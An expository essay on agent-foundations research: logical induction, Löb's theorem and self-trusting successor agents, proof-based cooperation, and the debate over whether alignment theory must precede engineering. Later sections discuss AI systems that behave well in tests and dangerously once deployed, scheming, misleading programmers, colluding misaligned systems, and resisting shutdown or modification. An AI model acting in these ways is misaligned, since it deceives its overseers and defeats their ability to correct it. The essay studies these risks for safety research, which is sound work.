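Suppose the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the deductive process proves the sentence on day 10, the trader will have spent $5. After that, each 50-cent share is certain to be worth $1, so the trader's gains grow without limit, although it never had more than $5 at risk.

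To make this exact, call a world plausible on day n if it assigns true or false to every sentence in a way that agrees with the theorems published so far and with the rules for words like "and", "or" and "not". Let $T_i$ be the trader's order on day $i$, including the cash it pays or receives, and let $\mathbb{W}(\cdot)$ be the value of a set of holdings in world $\mathbb{W}$. The trader exploits the market if the set

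$$\left\{\, \mathbb{W}\Big(\sum_{i \le n} T_i\Big) \;:\; n \ge 1,\ \mathbb{W} \text{ plausible on day } n \,\right\}$$

has a lower bound but no upper bound. In other words, there is a limit to how badly the trader's position can ever look, and none to how well. A market satisfies the logical induction criterion if no efficiently computable trader exploits it, and Garrabrant and colleagues call such a market a logical inductor.

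*Logical Induction* values a trader's holdings in plausible worlds because some sentences are never proved or disproved. Suppose the axioms prove "φ or ψ" but prove neither φ nor ψ. A trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents, for a total of $5. Once the process publishes "φ or ψ", at least one of the two is true in every plausible world, so the shares are worth at least $10. A trader who could keep doing this would exploit the market even though none of these shares ever pays out.

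The criterion relaxes the standard set by an older argument for probability theory. Somebody whose beliefs break the laws of probability will accept a set of bets, known as a Dutch book, on which they are sure to lose. But a bookmaker who knows a theorem can arrange a sure loss for anybody who hasn't proved it, so only a reasoner who knew all of mathematics would be safe. Garrabrant and colleagues require protection only against bookmakers whose strategies are quick to compute.

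They also require a trader's orders to change continuously as prices change. Otherwise, a sentence such as "I am true if and only if my price is below 50 cents" would have no stable price. Below 50 cents, a share is worth $1, so traders profit by buying it. At 50 cents or more, it is worth nothing, so they profit by selling it. A trader that could switch abruptly would buy at every price below 50 cents and sell at every other price. If its orders must change continuously, there is some price at which it neither buys nor sells.

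Garrabrant and colleagues use the same idea to prove that every deductive process has a logical inductor that a computer can run. For any single trader, they can find prices at which it makes no trades. Their algorithm works through a list of all the traders, adding more of them each day to one large trader, and sets prices that the large trader can't exploit.

### What a logical inductor learns

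Most theorems about logical inductors have the same kind of proof, which shows that if the market lacked some good property, an efficient trader could make money from the fault. For example, if the price of a sentence kept swinging from below 40 cents to above 60 cents and back, a trader could buy low and sell high, gaining at least 20 cents each time. So every price eventually settles. Similar arguments show that the final prices obey the laws of probability, with theorems at $1 and contradictions at $0.

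Logical inductors learn patterns before the proofs arrive. A much cruder method, which prices each sentence at zero until a proof is found, also gets every theorem right eventually, but it doesn't learn these patterns. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but nobody can prove this in general, and its running time grows enormously with its input. For each input n, the statement "the output is 0, 1 or 2" is easy to write down, but proving it means running the program. Garrabrant and colleagues show that the price of the nth statement on day n approaches $1, however long the proof takes. If the price kept falling below 95 cents, a trader could repeatedly buy one share, wait for the proof and collect at least 5 cents of profit, never risking more than $1. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to G. H. Hardy, who could learn to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved results after verifying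 enough of them.

In other sequences, the only thing to learn is a frequency. One example is a series of digits of pi so far along that no trader has time to compute them. If these digits look random to every reasoner with as much running time as the inductor, the day-n price of the statement "the nth digit in the series is a 7" approaches 10 cents, long before the deductive process reaches that digit. If the price stayed at 15 cents, traders could profit by selling shares that pay $1 only about one time in ten, and if it stayed at 5 cents, they could profit by buying them. Nobody has proved that the digits of pi are this hard to predict, but if there were a quick way to predict them, a logical inductor would learn to use it.

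Logical inductors also have accurate beliefs about their own current prices. If the deductive process leaves some sentences undecided, an inductor can learn about them from observation. In the limit, it predicts sequences as well as Solomonoff induction does, apart from a fixed amount of error.

Garrabrant and colleagues compiled 17 properties that people had wanted from a theory of logical uncertainty. They designed their algorithm so that a computer can run it and no efficient trader can exploit it. Those are two of the 17 properties, and ten others followed. This is good evidence that the no-exploitation criterion captures something general about reasoning, since a definition built to fit a list would probably not yield so many properties it wasn't designed to have.

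One of the remaining desirable properties is that a reasoner becomes certain of a general law as it sees more and more instances and no exceptions. No computable method can do this and also have beliefs that are logically consistent in the limit. A logical inductor may therefore become almost sure of each new statement about the program's output without ever becoming certain that they are all true.

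The guarantees are of little help to somebody building an agent. They hold only in the long run, and Garrabrant and colleagues have only poor bounds on how long that is. The researchers also prove that a logical inductor is still a logical inductor if somebody changes its prices on any finite number of days, so the prices could be complete nonsense for the first million days and still meet the criterion. They call their own algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It uses computing time inefficiently and has no way to prioritize particular questions, so an agent that needed to know by noon whether a bridge would hold could not make the inductor focus on that question.

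### Judging a smarter successor

Soares and Fallenstein thought that people would probably build a generally intelligent system that then improved itself or designed something better, rather than design a superintelligence directly. They expected the outcome to depend on how well the first system judged its own changes. In *Vingean Reflection*, a MIRI report from January 2015, they wanted that judgement to be reliable even if the later versions were far more intelligent than the system judging them.

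Engineers could use existing methods to verify that a military drone obeys its rules of engagement. An AI general running a whole war would be much harder to verify, since it would be valuable for finding strategies nobody had thought of. An agent faces the same difficulty with a smarter successor. It can't check what the successor would do in every situation, because if it could, the successor would not be any smarter. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called this the Vingean principle in 2013. The agent has to judge the successor by its general properties, such as its goal and method of reasoning.

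Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied agents that approve the construction of other agents very like themselves, which they called tiling agents because the design repeats like tiles on a floor. The work was refined at two MIRI workshops, in November 2012 and April 2013, according to the announcement of their draft, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. Demski and Garrabrant distinguish this problem from the harder one of building a successor that is more intelligent and still trustworthy. They add that the harder problem can arise even if an agent never rewrites its code, because an agent that learns for many years may become much smarter, and to an embedded agent its future self is just another part of the world.

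Early work modelled an agent's trust in its successors as formal proof. Engineers already use formal logic where they need very high confidence, as in autopilot software, and an agent that changed itself many times would need even more confidence. If each change had a one-in-a-million chance of corrupting the agent's goals, the goals would have only a 37% chance of being intact after a million independent changes.

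### Why an agent cannot simply trust its own logic

Let T be a formal theory that includes ordinary arithmetic. Suppose an agent acts only when it has proved in T that the action is safe. It is deciding whether to switch on a successor that follows the same rule.

1. The successor will take an action b only if T proves "b is safe".
2. The first agent doesn't know which action that will be. To approve the successor, it needs the general principle that if T proves "b is safe", then b is safe.
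3. The first agent relies only on proofs in T, so T itself has to prove this principle for every b.
4. By Löb's theorem, T can prove "if T proves that b is safe, then b is safe" only if T proves that b is safe.

So the agent could approve the successor only if it could prove every possible action safe, including actions the successor would never take. If an action b is provably unsafe, the principle requires the theory T to prove that it will never also prove b safe. This would prove that T is consistent, and Kurt Gödel showed that no consistent theory of this kind can prove its own consistency.

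Löb's theorem is surprising because it seems harmless for a reliable theory to affirm that what it proves is true. The proof assumes that a theory T proves "if T proves P, then P", and it uses a self-referential sentence L, defined as "if T proves L, then P".

1. If T proves L, then T proves "if T proves L, then P", because that is what L states.
2. If T proves L, then T also proves "T proves L", because checking a proof is a mechanical task that T can describe.
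3. Combining these, if T proves L, then T proves P. This argument is simple enough to carry out within T.
4. T was assumed to prove "if T proves P, then P". So T proves "if T proves L, then P".
5. But that sentence is L. So T proves L, and therefore also proves "T proves L".
6. From steps 4 and 5, T proves P.

This argument doesn't depend on P being true, so a theory that proved its own reliability for every P would prove every P, including false ones. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that the same argument makes several standard logics of knowledge and belief inconsistent once they can express sentences like L. Game theorists, philosophers and computer scientists base most of their models of agents on these logics. The paper proposes two replacements that avoid the inconsistency.

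### Weaker and weaker theories

The agent can, however, trust a successor that reasons in a weaker theory. Let $T_0$ be the original theory, and let $T_1$ be $T_0$ plus the assumption that whatever $T_0$ proves is true. $T_2$ adds the same assumption about $T_1$, and so on. An agent that reasons in $T_5$ can approve a successor that acts on proofs in $T_4$. That successor can then approve one that uses $T_3$. The fifth successor uses $T_0$ and can't approve another agent of its kind.

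Starting with a higher-numbered theory only delays this. An agent that began with $T_{1000}$ and replaced itself every day would run out of theories in less than three years. Each successor can also prove less than the agent that built it, even though the process is meant to produce smarter agents.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's draft describes two ways to continue the sequence forever without letting any agent's powers of proof fall below a chosen level. One of them, Benya Fallenstein's parametric polymorphism, replaces the number of steps left with an unspecified number κ. Each agent assumes that κ is greater than zero and reads whatever its successor proves as a statement about κ − 1. Since κ has no fixed value, every agent in the sequence can use the same theory.

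Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar's *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* (2015) implements some of this reasoning in HOL4, a working program that helps people write proofs and checks them. They added an assumption from set theory that a certain very large infinite set exists. With this assumption, HOL4 can construct a model of its own original logic, in which everything that logic proves is true. They also made sure that a statement meant the same inside the model as outside it, so that a user could go from "φ is provable" to φ itself. By assuming an endless series of such sets, they extended the method to systems that replace themselves. Löb's theorem still limits the method, since the logic it shows to be trustworthy is weaker than the logic used to show this.

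Trusting successors too much also causes problems. In a puzzle that Yudkowsky called the procrastination paradox, an agent has to press a button at some point, and it doesn't matter when. If the agent can always prove that its successor will make sure the button gets pressed, it has no reason to press it now. Each successor can reason the same way, so none of them ever presses it. A theory of trust therefore has to let an agent rely on good successors without also approving a chain of successors that each leave the task to the next.

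A designer could instead limit what the successor is allowed to do. In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), the mathematician Nik Weaver suggests letting the successor think but not act. The first agent then never gives general permission to act, and only has to decide whether to accept the successor's judgement about a particular action, which Weaver's logic can handle. For an agent that rewrites itself, this could mean making some parts of its code off limits. The drawback is that the less intelligent agent still has to authorise everything.

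Perrier (2026) argues that such limits are unavoidable, because any system that modifies itself can change only some of its parts. People, for example, can think about almost anything but can't consciously control most of what their bodies do. A commenter on *seeking collaborators*, a call to join the research on tiling, asked whether designers could accept a fixed top level in the learning algorithm and still let the AI underneath become very powerful. The commenter thought this might make useful properties easier to prove, but that an AI which improved itself to superintelligence would still face Löb's obstacle.

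### Programs that cooperate by proof

Löb's theorem keeps agents from trusting their own logic, but it also lets some programs cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma when they can read each other's source code beforehand. The easiest way to cooperate is for each program to cooperate only if the two are identical. Neither player can then gain by submitting a different program. But *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that this approach is fragile, because adding a comment to one copy makes the programs defect against each other.

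Mihály Bárász and others avoided this with FairBot, a program that cooperates exactly when it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. They developed it at MIRI's April 2013 workshop and published it in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014). Let P be the sentence "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". T can prove "if T proves P, then P" by examining FairBot's code, so by Löb's theorem T also proves P, as *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) explains.

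The successor problem had the same form, but the agent had no independent way to establish "if T proves that b is safe, then b is safe". The corresponding sentence for FairBot is true because its code makes it cooperate when it finds a proof of cooperation.

A player can't gain by replacing FairBot with a program that defects, because a theory that proves only true statements will never prove that the defector cooperates. FairBot misses some chances to gain by defecting, since it also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everybody. A more complicated program, PrudentBot, defects against that program but still cooperates with FairBot and itself.

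The original FairBot has unlimited time to search for proofs. Andrew Critch removed this assumption in the 2016 paper by proving a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Two FairBots that stop searching after a fixed number of steps still cooperate if the limit is high enough. This is one of the few results in the area that applies to agents with finite resources. It still requires source code that people can prove things about, and nobody can prove much about a large neural network's choices from its weights.

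### Trust based on probabilities

Most real agents would judge their successors by probability, as people do. Critics of the early work objected that people constantly plan for their future selves without proving anything, so the obstacle might come from modeling agents with formal logic. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. Soares and Fallenstein responded to such objections by saying that many of the same difficulties reappeared in early probabilistic logics.

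Logical induction made substantial progress on these questions as they apply to beliefs. A logical inductor trusts its future beliefs more than its present ones. Roughly, on the assumption that it will later give a statement a probability above 90%, it gives the statement at least about 90% now. It avoids paradox because it never relies on exact statements about its own probabilities. But the future self it trusts is the same algorithm after more computation, and the theorem doesn't cover agents that redesign themselves or act.

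In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Hsia and Rapoport proved theorems about agents that act. They say an agent trusts a later version of itself if it would not prefer to modify that version, given the chance. A property tiles if the agent's earlier versions would not prefer to change its later ones in ways that remove the property. The agents in the paper follow updateless decision theory, which means they do what they would have wanted to commit to in advance.

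In the simplest case, the agent chooses its whole policy at once. Demski and colleagues assume that the world is fair, meaning that an agent's success depends on what it does and not on how it thinks. Then for any policy that involves self-modification, another policy produces the same behaviour without it and does equally well, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because the agent has settled everything beforehand and never has to trust a later decision.

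A more realistic agent decides what to do in each situation as it arises, but it may then fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose somebody asks an agent to press a red or a green button, erases its memory of the choice, and asks again, telling it that this is the second time. The agent gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing for a mixture. If it thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that it presses red the other time, it does better on average by pressing red this time too. It may therefore end up with $5, and it would have been right to modify itself beforehand.

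Demski and colleagues can rule out such cases by assuming that the agent's actions already fit together well, but they admit that an agent which trusts itself on this basis rests on a "bold and unjustifiable assumption". Their strongest theorem comes closer to what the Vingean principle asks for. The agent knows the rule by which it will make its later choices but not what they will be, and it still has no reason to modify itself. The theorem needs several assumptions:

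- Each modification changes what the agent does in just one situation and can't trigger further modifications.
- The agent expects its separate choices to work well together.
- The agent's estimate of how well its later choice will turn out is at least as high as if it already knew which choice was best.

The last of these is like knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is, and Demski and colleagues concede that it almost violates the Vingean principle. A later note, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, allows the estimate to be wrong. If the error is never more than ε, no modification will look better than the alternatives by more than ε. To remove any remaining preference for self-modification, the error has to shrink to zero as the agent learns, for all possible modifications together. The note does not show that any learning agent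 achieves this.

The limit on modifications may be hard to drop entirely. An agent can learn from experience whether a temporary change was a good idea, but it can never see all the consequences of a permanent one, because they continue for as long as the agent does.

### What a designer could guarantee

Nobody has yet proved a tiling theorem for an agent that is realistically uncertain about its own computations. Demski and colleagues start from logical induction, but it combines badly with updateless decision theory. An updateless agent honours the commitments that its earliest self would have made, and a logical inductor's earliest beliefs can be almost anything. The inductor also can't plan for the different beliefs it might later have, because on any given day it has probabilities for only finitely many sentences, and a sentence describing its full set of beliefs would be much longer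 than any of them.

In unpublished work, Sam Eisenstat has proposed a modified form of logical induction that deals with the size problem. Demski and colleagues conjecture that this modified form and some further conditions would be enough for a better theorem, though they expect the theorem's assumptions to remain "woefully unrealistic".

If the research succeeded, a designer who had built an agent with some safety property could show that the agent would have no motive to remove it, whether by rewriting its own code or by manipulating people. Testing the first version could not give the same assurance about an agent that was going to change itself millions of times. But the designer would still have to find the right property and build it into the first version, because an agent could pass a harmful goal on to its successors just as well as a good one.

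Demski and colleagues hope to apply the same mathematics to trust between people and AI. They could put people in the place of the earlier agent and study whether those who built an AI to a given plan would later have reason to wish they had built it differently. They could also have the AI judge people, and study whether it would be content to let them change it or shut it down, which Soares and Fallenstein had treated as a separate part of their agenda. Either use would require theorems well beyond the present ones, which assume, among other things, that every self-modification works exactly as the agent intended. Without that assumption, an agent could meet all of the theorem's conditions on its motives and still delete by mistake the safeguards it wanted to keep.

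## Why would theory have to come before engineering?

Engineers often build things that work before anybody can explain them, so the foundations-first claim needs an argument for why superhuman agents are different. Daniel Dewey tried to write one down in 2017. He led technical AI safety work at the Open Philanthropy Project, a charitable funder that had given MIRI a grant despite strong reservations about its research. Dewey and his colleagues spent more than 100 hours on detailed versions of MIRI's case, but they didn't find these versions persuasive or think that they captured MIRI's views very well. He fell back on a simpler argument:

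1. Advanced AI will have a huge effect on the world, and with many plausible systems, people will be unable to intervene once the system is capable enough.
2. Designers who have no satisfying description of how an AI should reason and make decisions will probably make many mistakes.
3. Even minor mistakes in the design are likely to cause catastrophic misalignment.
4. So designers without such a description will probably cause a catastrophe, and they should understand what they are doing before they build.

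Dewey took the argument to be that deep understanding is valuable because it protects against problems nobody has thought of. The argument doesn't include any particular way an AI could go wrong.

Dewey accepted much of this. He agreed that people should be very worried about an advanced AI unless they have some description of what it is doing that makes them confident in it, but he doubted that MIRI's research would supply one. Any description that justifies confidence would meet his condition. An account of how one particular system works, or of how training shapes systems, might be enough. Step 2 is much narrower because it requires an account of how an AI *should* reason.

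AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, wants a theory of training. It argues that without one, people are essentially building general AI by trial and error. With one, developers might forecast when a model is likely to start scheming (hiding its real aims until it can act on them) and intervene during training. So someone can agree that building without understanding is dangerous and still see no special need for a theory of agency.

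### Small choices made early

Nate Soares of MIRI replied to Dewey and rewrote the third step. He claimed that designers can make many early choices that seem small but leave the finished system extremely hard to align, though he didn't think every minor mistake would be disastrous.

He compared these to a decision about the programming language C in the early 1970s. C marks the end of a piece of text with a zero after the last character, when it could have stored the text's length at the beginning. If the zero is missing, a program may continue into memory that holds something else. This design is still a major source of security holes.

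Soares didn't expect an advanced AI's code to be free of bugs, or think that anyone had to prove it safe before running it. He thought a serious design flaw would most likely result in a system that didn't work. If a safety-conscious team failed, he thought it would most probably be because it never built general AI, or because it couldn't find a solution in a reasonable time after quite easily seeing that its system was misaligned.

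Soares's version is more believable than Dewey's, but it supports a different conclusion. A team that can see its system is misaligned can leave it switched off while somebody works on the theory. A catastrophe happens only if the team loses patience or a less careful competitor goes ahead. Theory therefore has to come early because it is slow and time may be short. Whether that is true depends on how AI companies compete, which can't be determined by proving theorems about agents.

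The history of C is good evidence that small early choices can do lasting damage, but it doesn't show that designers need a new theory to avoid such choices. Storing the length was already an option, and C's designers could have chosen it if they had foreseen how people would use the language.

Soares also put less emphasis than Dewey on unknown problems. He said that MIRI had several foreseeable kinds of failure in mind:

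- The system steers towards extreme solutions, at the edges of what its goal allows.
- The system's goal matches the intended one while the system is weak, but the two come apart as it becomes more capable.
- The system has a reason to mislead its programmers, because it expects to achieve more of its goal if they believe something false.

Dewey had trouble seeing how these failures connected to the research. For instance, MIRI worked on logical uncertainty without picturing a specific accident that would result from not understanding it. Soares explained that any system reasoning about the physical world would have this kind of uncertainty, and that people who understood such reasoning would be better able to direct it at the right problem. He expected each piece of theory to help a little with many failures. He added that MIRI would have chosen different research if it had expected very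 different failures. This is a reasonable way to choose topics, but it makes the argument hard to check, because Soares didn't trace the steps from any theoretical result to a specific failure it would prevent.

### Why not build, test and repair?

If people could always intervene later, engineers could fix each problem as it appeared, as they usually do. MIRI argued in 2015 that testing a superhuman system was essential but could not be sufficient.

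Its example was a 2002 experiment by Bird and Layzell. They used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies designs and keeps the best, to find a circuit that would produce an oscillating signal. One of the circuits it found used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio receiver and amplified a signal from a nearby computer, instead of using the capacitors a human designer would have relied on. If the researchers had tested the algorithm on a simulated board that left out radio waves, they would have had no warning that it might produce such a circuit on a real one. MIRI concluded that people also need to understand how a search works and why it should produce only acceptable solutions.

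The example shows that tests can miss whatever the testers leave out. But a genetic algorithm is a simple procedure, and understanding it would not have led anyone to expect a radio. To predict the radio, Bird and Layzell would have had to think about the computer in the room.

A more serious problem is that future agents might act harmlessly to pass a test and then act dangerously once in use. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* notes that this possibility makes a clean test result weaker evidence of safety. The review argues that it would be better to build systems that people have theoretical reasons to consider safe, or that are easier to verify.

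In the discussion of Dewey's argument, one commenter thought the need for theory depended on the speed of progress. If AI improved suddenly, people might get only one attempt and would have to get the fundamentals right. If it improved gradually, they could test it extensively, see warning signs and try various safety methods. Another commenter replied that gradual progress might not help, because an AI that still needed people's cooperation would have a reason to behave well until it no longer needed it. So the claim that people cannot intervene in time depends mainly on failures staying hidden. Dewey was fairly sure that some failures would not appear in weaker systems. But if a lack of theory caused many unforeseen problems, he thought some informative ones were more likely to appear early than all of them were to stay hidden until AI was extremely powerful. In that case, he expected alignment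 researchers to notice whether more theory would help.

### Reasoning that nobody designed

Bird and Layzell understood their search procedure but could not predict what it would find. In 2017, Jessica Taylor, then at MIRI, based an argument on this kind of difference. She distinguished top-level reasoning, which a system's designers understand as an algorithm, from subsystem reasoning, which the top level produces and the designers by default don't understand as an algorithm.

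AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, has both designed and learned parts. Its designers wrote the top-level procedures for searching through possible sequences of moves and learning from games against itself. But one of its neural networks also suggests moves, and any reasoning inside that network, perhaps including some prediction of what each move leads to, comes from training.

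In AlphaGo, the top level still explains most of the performance. Taylor thought Solomonoff induction would be different. Its top level is the rule for weighting programs and discarding those that get the data wrong. But some of the programs contain intelligent reasoners, and with enough computing power, she expected these reasoners to dominate the predictions. Someone could then understand the rule perfectly without knowing what was producing the answers.

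Taylor was concerned with good consequentialist reasoning, which means choosing actions well by predicting their consequences. People do it when they make plans that take years, or learn a skill because it will be useful later. She stated MIRI's main concern in five steps:

1. The first AI systems capable of a pivotal act, meaning one that decisively changes the world's future, will use good consequentialist reasoning.
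2. Ordinary AI development will not produce such reasoning at the top level.
3. So these systems will have it only in their subsystems.
4. Such a subsystem will probably come with a more or less random goal, which will not match human interests.
5. So ordinary development will produce powerful systems with the wrong goals, causing a catastrophe.

Taylor's argument came out of a conversation with Owen Cotton-Barratt, an Oxford researcher, who then said how far he accepted each step. He was most sceptical of step 1, because he thought a system might reason very well about consequences in one domain and not at all outside it, as AlphaGo does with Go, and still be capable of a pivotal act. He therefore thought limiting an AI's domain was a promising approach, although some domains might be broad enough for a misbehaving system to do great damage. Another commenter questioned whether the argument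 needs step 1, since a system with mediocre reasoning could also have a bad goal.

Neither Cotton-Barratt nor Taylor had a firm opinion on step 2. Step 2 looks stronger now because the leading AI systems are large neural networks, so most of their reasoning is subsystem reasoning in Taylor's sense.

On step 4, Cotton-Barratt's first thought was that training would push a system's goal towards something reasonable, though the example of Solomonoff induction made him less sure. Taylor doubted that training would narrow the goal much, because systems with different final goals have reasons to do many of the same things along the way. For example, an employee who loves the work and one who only wants a promotion may both do it well, and a manager who sees only the work can't tell them apart.

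Human evolution gives step 4 some support. In its 2018 strategy update, MIRI pointed out that evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but people ended up with goals that were only correlated with this. They now pursue those goals through ice cream and birth control, even when it means having fewer children. But the goals are far from random, since liking sweet food and sex helped our ancestors reproduce. Developers can also at least try to examine an AI and change its training when they find a problem, which had no equivalent in evolution. The example shows that selection can produce the wrong goal, but not that the goal will be unrelated to the right one.

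On step 5, Cotton-Barratt thought a catastrophe quite likely if the systems were extremely powerful and less likely if they were only moderately powerful. AI might also become able to stabilise the world before it became able to destroy the world, or there might never be a single system capable of a pivotal act. Taylor agreed that things would be messier with many systems, but she worried that misaligned ones would find a way to cooperate with each other.

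Soares added that he still expected people to be able to reach dangerous capability without the theory, as the 2014 agenda had allowed. He wrote that he would be less worried "by a decent margin" if he thought capability required the theory, because nobody could then build the dangerous system without first learning things that might help align it. He thought people needed the theory to ensure that the important reasoning happened in parts of the system they could understand. The fact that AI companies have built capable systems without a theory of agency is therefore not evidence against his argument. Evidence against it would have to be about whether those systems can be trusted.

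### Four ways to avoid the danger

Even if all five steps are right, they show only that ordinary development is dangerous. Taylor listed four paths that might avoid the danger:

| Path | What people would do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Limited AI | Do the long-range reasoning themselves and use AI as a tool | It takes more human labour and may be much less effective than AI that reasons for itself |
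| Familiar algorithms stay in charge | Rely on future systems being explained mostly by their top level, like AlphaGo | Nobody has a theory of good reasoning even in principle, and theory usually lags behind practice |
| Theory of good reasoning | Find a simple core of good reasoning and build AI around it | There is no clear argument that MIRI's chosen problems lead to it |
| Aligned subsystems | Learn to align a messy system whose best reasoning is in a trained part | Researchers disagree, on technical grounds, about whether this can work |

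Only the third path needs MIRI's research. Taylor herself said the choice of problems such as decision theory rested mostly on intuitions that were hard to argue for explicitly. Researchers might study good reasoning in other ways, for example by working out how to train agents that plan with a learned model of their world.

The foundations-first claim follows only if the other three paths fail. The first path depends on whether people can do what they want without AI that plans for itself, or can agree to accept the loss of efficiency. The second, relying on researchers' tacit understanding, has become less likely to succeed as neural networks have taken over more of what AI systems do. When Taylor wrote, she could still hope it would be enough, since AlphaGo's search already dealt with a small part of logical uncertainty without a formal theory of it. The fourth was the research programme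 of Paul Christiano, who had worked on MIRI's approach before turning to machine learning. MIRI and the critics who shared its worries disagreed mainly about whether this programme could succeed.

### Deconfusion

Rice and Manheim's case for deconfusion doesn't require a finished theory. MIRI's 2018 update describes deconfusion as learning to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". Its example is infinity. A child who learns that 8 plus infinity is still infinity may want to subtract infinity from both sides and conclude that 8 is zero. In 1700, even the best mathematicians had no coherent way to think about such questions. Later mathematicians, including Georg Cantor, worked out better concepts, which an ordinary student can now learn.

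MIRI applied this to AI by arguing that a powerful AI would do a great deal of optimization, meaning that it would search very effectively for ways to reach its target. The more powerful the search, the more precisely people have to aim it. But Soares, who wrote the update, couldn't explain exactly what he meant by "optimization" or "aiming" without talking nonsense, and he took this as a sign that the concepts weren't ready.

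Soares gave the example of a chess program, which seems unlikely to take over the world however much computing power it has, partly because it reasons only about a chessboard. Some alignment difficulties seem to arise only when a system reasons about the real world, but it is hard to say what reasoning about the real world means. It can't require an accurate model of reality, because ancient hunter-gatherers reasoned well about the world while believing that spirits filled the forest. Soares could not say why their picture counts as a model of the world and a chessboard doesn't. Until somebody can, a designer who wants to keep an AI from reasoning about the world doesn't know exactly what to prevent.

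This is a good reason to do conceptual work, and MIRI could cite earlier progress of this kind. In the late 1990s, people often dismissed the danger by saying that somebody could just unplug the machine, and later writers explained why that might not work. But deconfusion includes no standard for how much clarity is enough, so engineers can't use it to decide when they could safely begin.

It also doesn't favour mathematics in particular. Rice set out an early version of the cases in *Plausible cases for HRAD work* (riceissa, 2020). In the comments, Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, said he was very excited about deconfusion but wanted it to draw more on cognitive science and less on logic. Rohin Shah, a critic of the agenda, doubted that imprecise ideas about reasoning would have much effect on real systems, because people would first have to learn something about machine learning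 from them, and then learn something about general AI from that. An imprecise theory could fail at either step. He made an exception for ideas that are directly about advanced AI, such as the answer to "just unplug it".

One of MIRI's own historical examples also raises doubt about whether theory must come first. Michael Faraday discovered many of the facts of electromagnetism by experiment, guided by intuitions that took him hundreds of pages of notes and diagrams to convey. James Clerk Maxwell read that work and reduced it to a few equations. MIRI uses the example to show how much faster a field can build once it has exact concepts. But Maxwell had Faraday's experiments to work from, so in this case deconfusion came after years of practical work on electromagnetism.

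### Can people have the theory first?

Theory can come first only if people can develop it before the systems exist. In 2015, MIRI argued that people had done this with computer chess. Edgar Allan Poe had argued in 1836 that no machine could play chess, because each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the one before, while no chess move follows necessarily from another. In 1950, Claude Shannon explained how a computer could play perfectly by searching through all the possible continuations. No computer could carry out this search, and a practical program, Deep Blue, didn't beat the world champion until 46 years later. MIRI concluded that somebody who can't say how to solve a problem with an unlimited computer probably isn't ready to design a practical solution.

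Chess is an odd example for MIRI to use, because it concerns capability, and MIRI accepted that people could build capable AI without a theory. Its other example, probability theory, fits better. MIRI granted that researchers could have gone quite far with neural networks without formally understanding probability. But they would have found it harder to build reliable systems, because they couldn't have stated the conditions under which their methods work, or checked whether a system gave some possibility a probability of zero, which means it can never learn that the possibility is true. A theory of agency might realistically help in similar ways, though the example supports only the weak claim that theory helps.

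*Agent foundations* (Altair, 2025) makes a stronger case for working without experiments. Alan Turing worked out what computers could do before anybody had built a general-purpose one, and Altair doubts that experiments helped him. Altair thinks agents can be studied the same way. Powerful agents don't exist yet, building one to experiment on would be too dangerous, and he doesn't think current AI models show what he wants to understand. He thinks researchers already have enough information about agents and need to understand it better.

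In a long reply to the essay, a critic objected that people remember the mathematics that turned out to be useful and forget the much larger amount that didn't. The critic added that researchers do have agents to study, namely humans and current AI models. If a theory explains nothing about either, it is hard to see why anyone should trust it about the first superhuman agent. Another reader answered that most experiments are forgotten too, and that Einstein's work on relativity and Turing's on computation began with thinking. The critic replied that scientists then tested such ideas by experiment and corrected or discarded many of them.

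The critic is right that a theory needs some check. Turing's case shows that people can sometimes develop the right concepts early, but engineers who used his theory could build a computer, see whether it worked and try again. On the foundations-first view, the builders of a superhuman agent might not get a second try. They would have to rely on an untested theory when it mattered most, unless they could test it on weaker agents first, which would mean doing some of the engineering before the theory was complete.

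### Which premise carries the weight?

Rice and Manheim distinguish four cases. One of them, incidental utility, implies nothing about whether theory or engineering has to come first. The other three entail the foundations-first claim, but only because each states that alignment is impossible without the research. These cases describe what a theory would be good for, but the claim of impossibility needs a separate argument.

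The two cases that call for an exact theory also differ about what the theory has to precede. If $P(x)$ means that people can understand and predict how an advanced AI system $x$ will act, one case needs this for some system and the other for every system:

$$\text{precise specification: } \exists x\, P(x) \qquad\qquad \text{prediction: } \forall x\, P(x)$$

If the theory covers only systems built according to it, engineers must have it before they design anything. A company could apply a theory that covers every system after training a network, but before putting the network to use. The prediction case therefore requires much more theory, but requires it before deployment rather than before engineering.

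Few people at MIRI seem to have hoped for a theory that general. Rice and Manheim found no MIRI researcher who had argued for the prediction case, although critics had attributed it to MIRI researchers. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher outside MIRI, said he was working towards such a theory and expected to succeed. Rob Bensinger of MIRI doubted that anybody could have one by the time general AI first appeared. In the same discussion, Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on alignment, thought it too ambitious because analysing arbitrary code is almost always intractable.

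Kosoy preferred to rank theories by the guarantees they give. The best would be a mathematical definition of alignment and a practical algorithm that provably meets it, or at least has the kind of evidence that supports cryptography. A weaker one would be a proof for an impractical algorithm, with informal reasons to think that a practical one behaves similarly. A still weaker one would be an exact model of every way to fail, with informal arguments that the chosen algorithm avoids them. She wrote that a sane civilisation would not build general AI until it had the best of these, but that people in the real world should use whatever theory is ready when competing projects become too dangerous to ignore.

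Rice and Manheim summarise the whole debate in a logical formula. The research is promising if

$$S \land \lnot M \land \big( I \lor (F \land U) \lor A \big)$$

where the letters stand for these statements:

- $S$: AI safety matters.
- $M$: research on making machine learning safe is promising.
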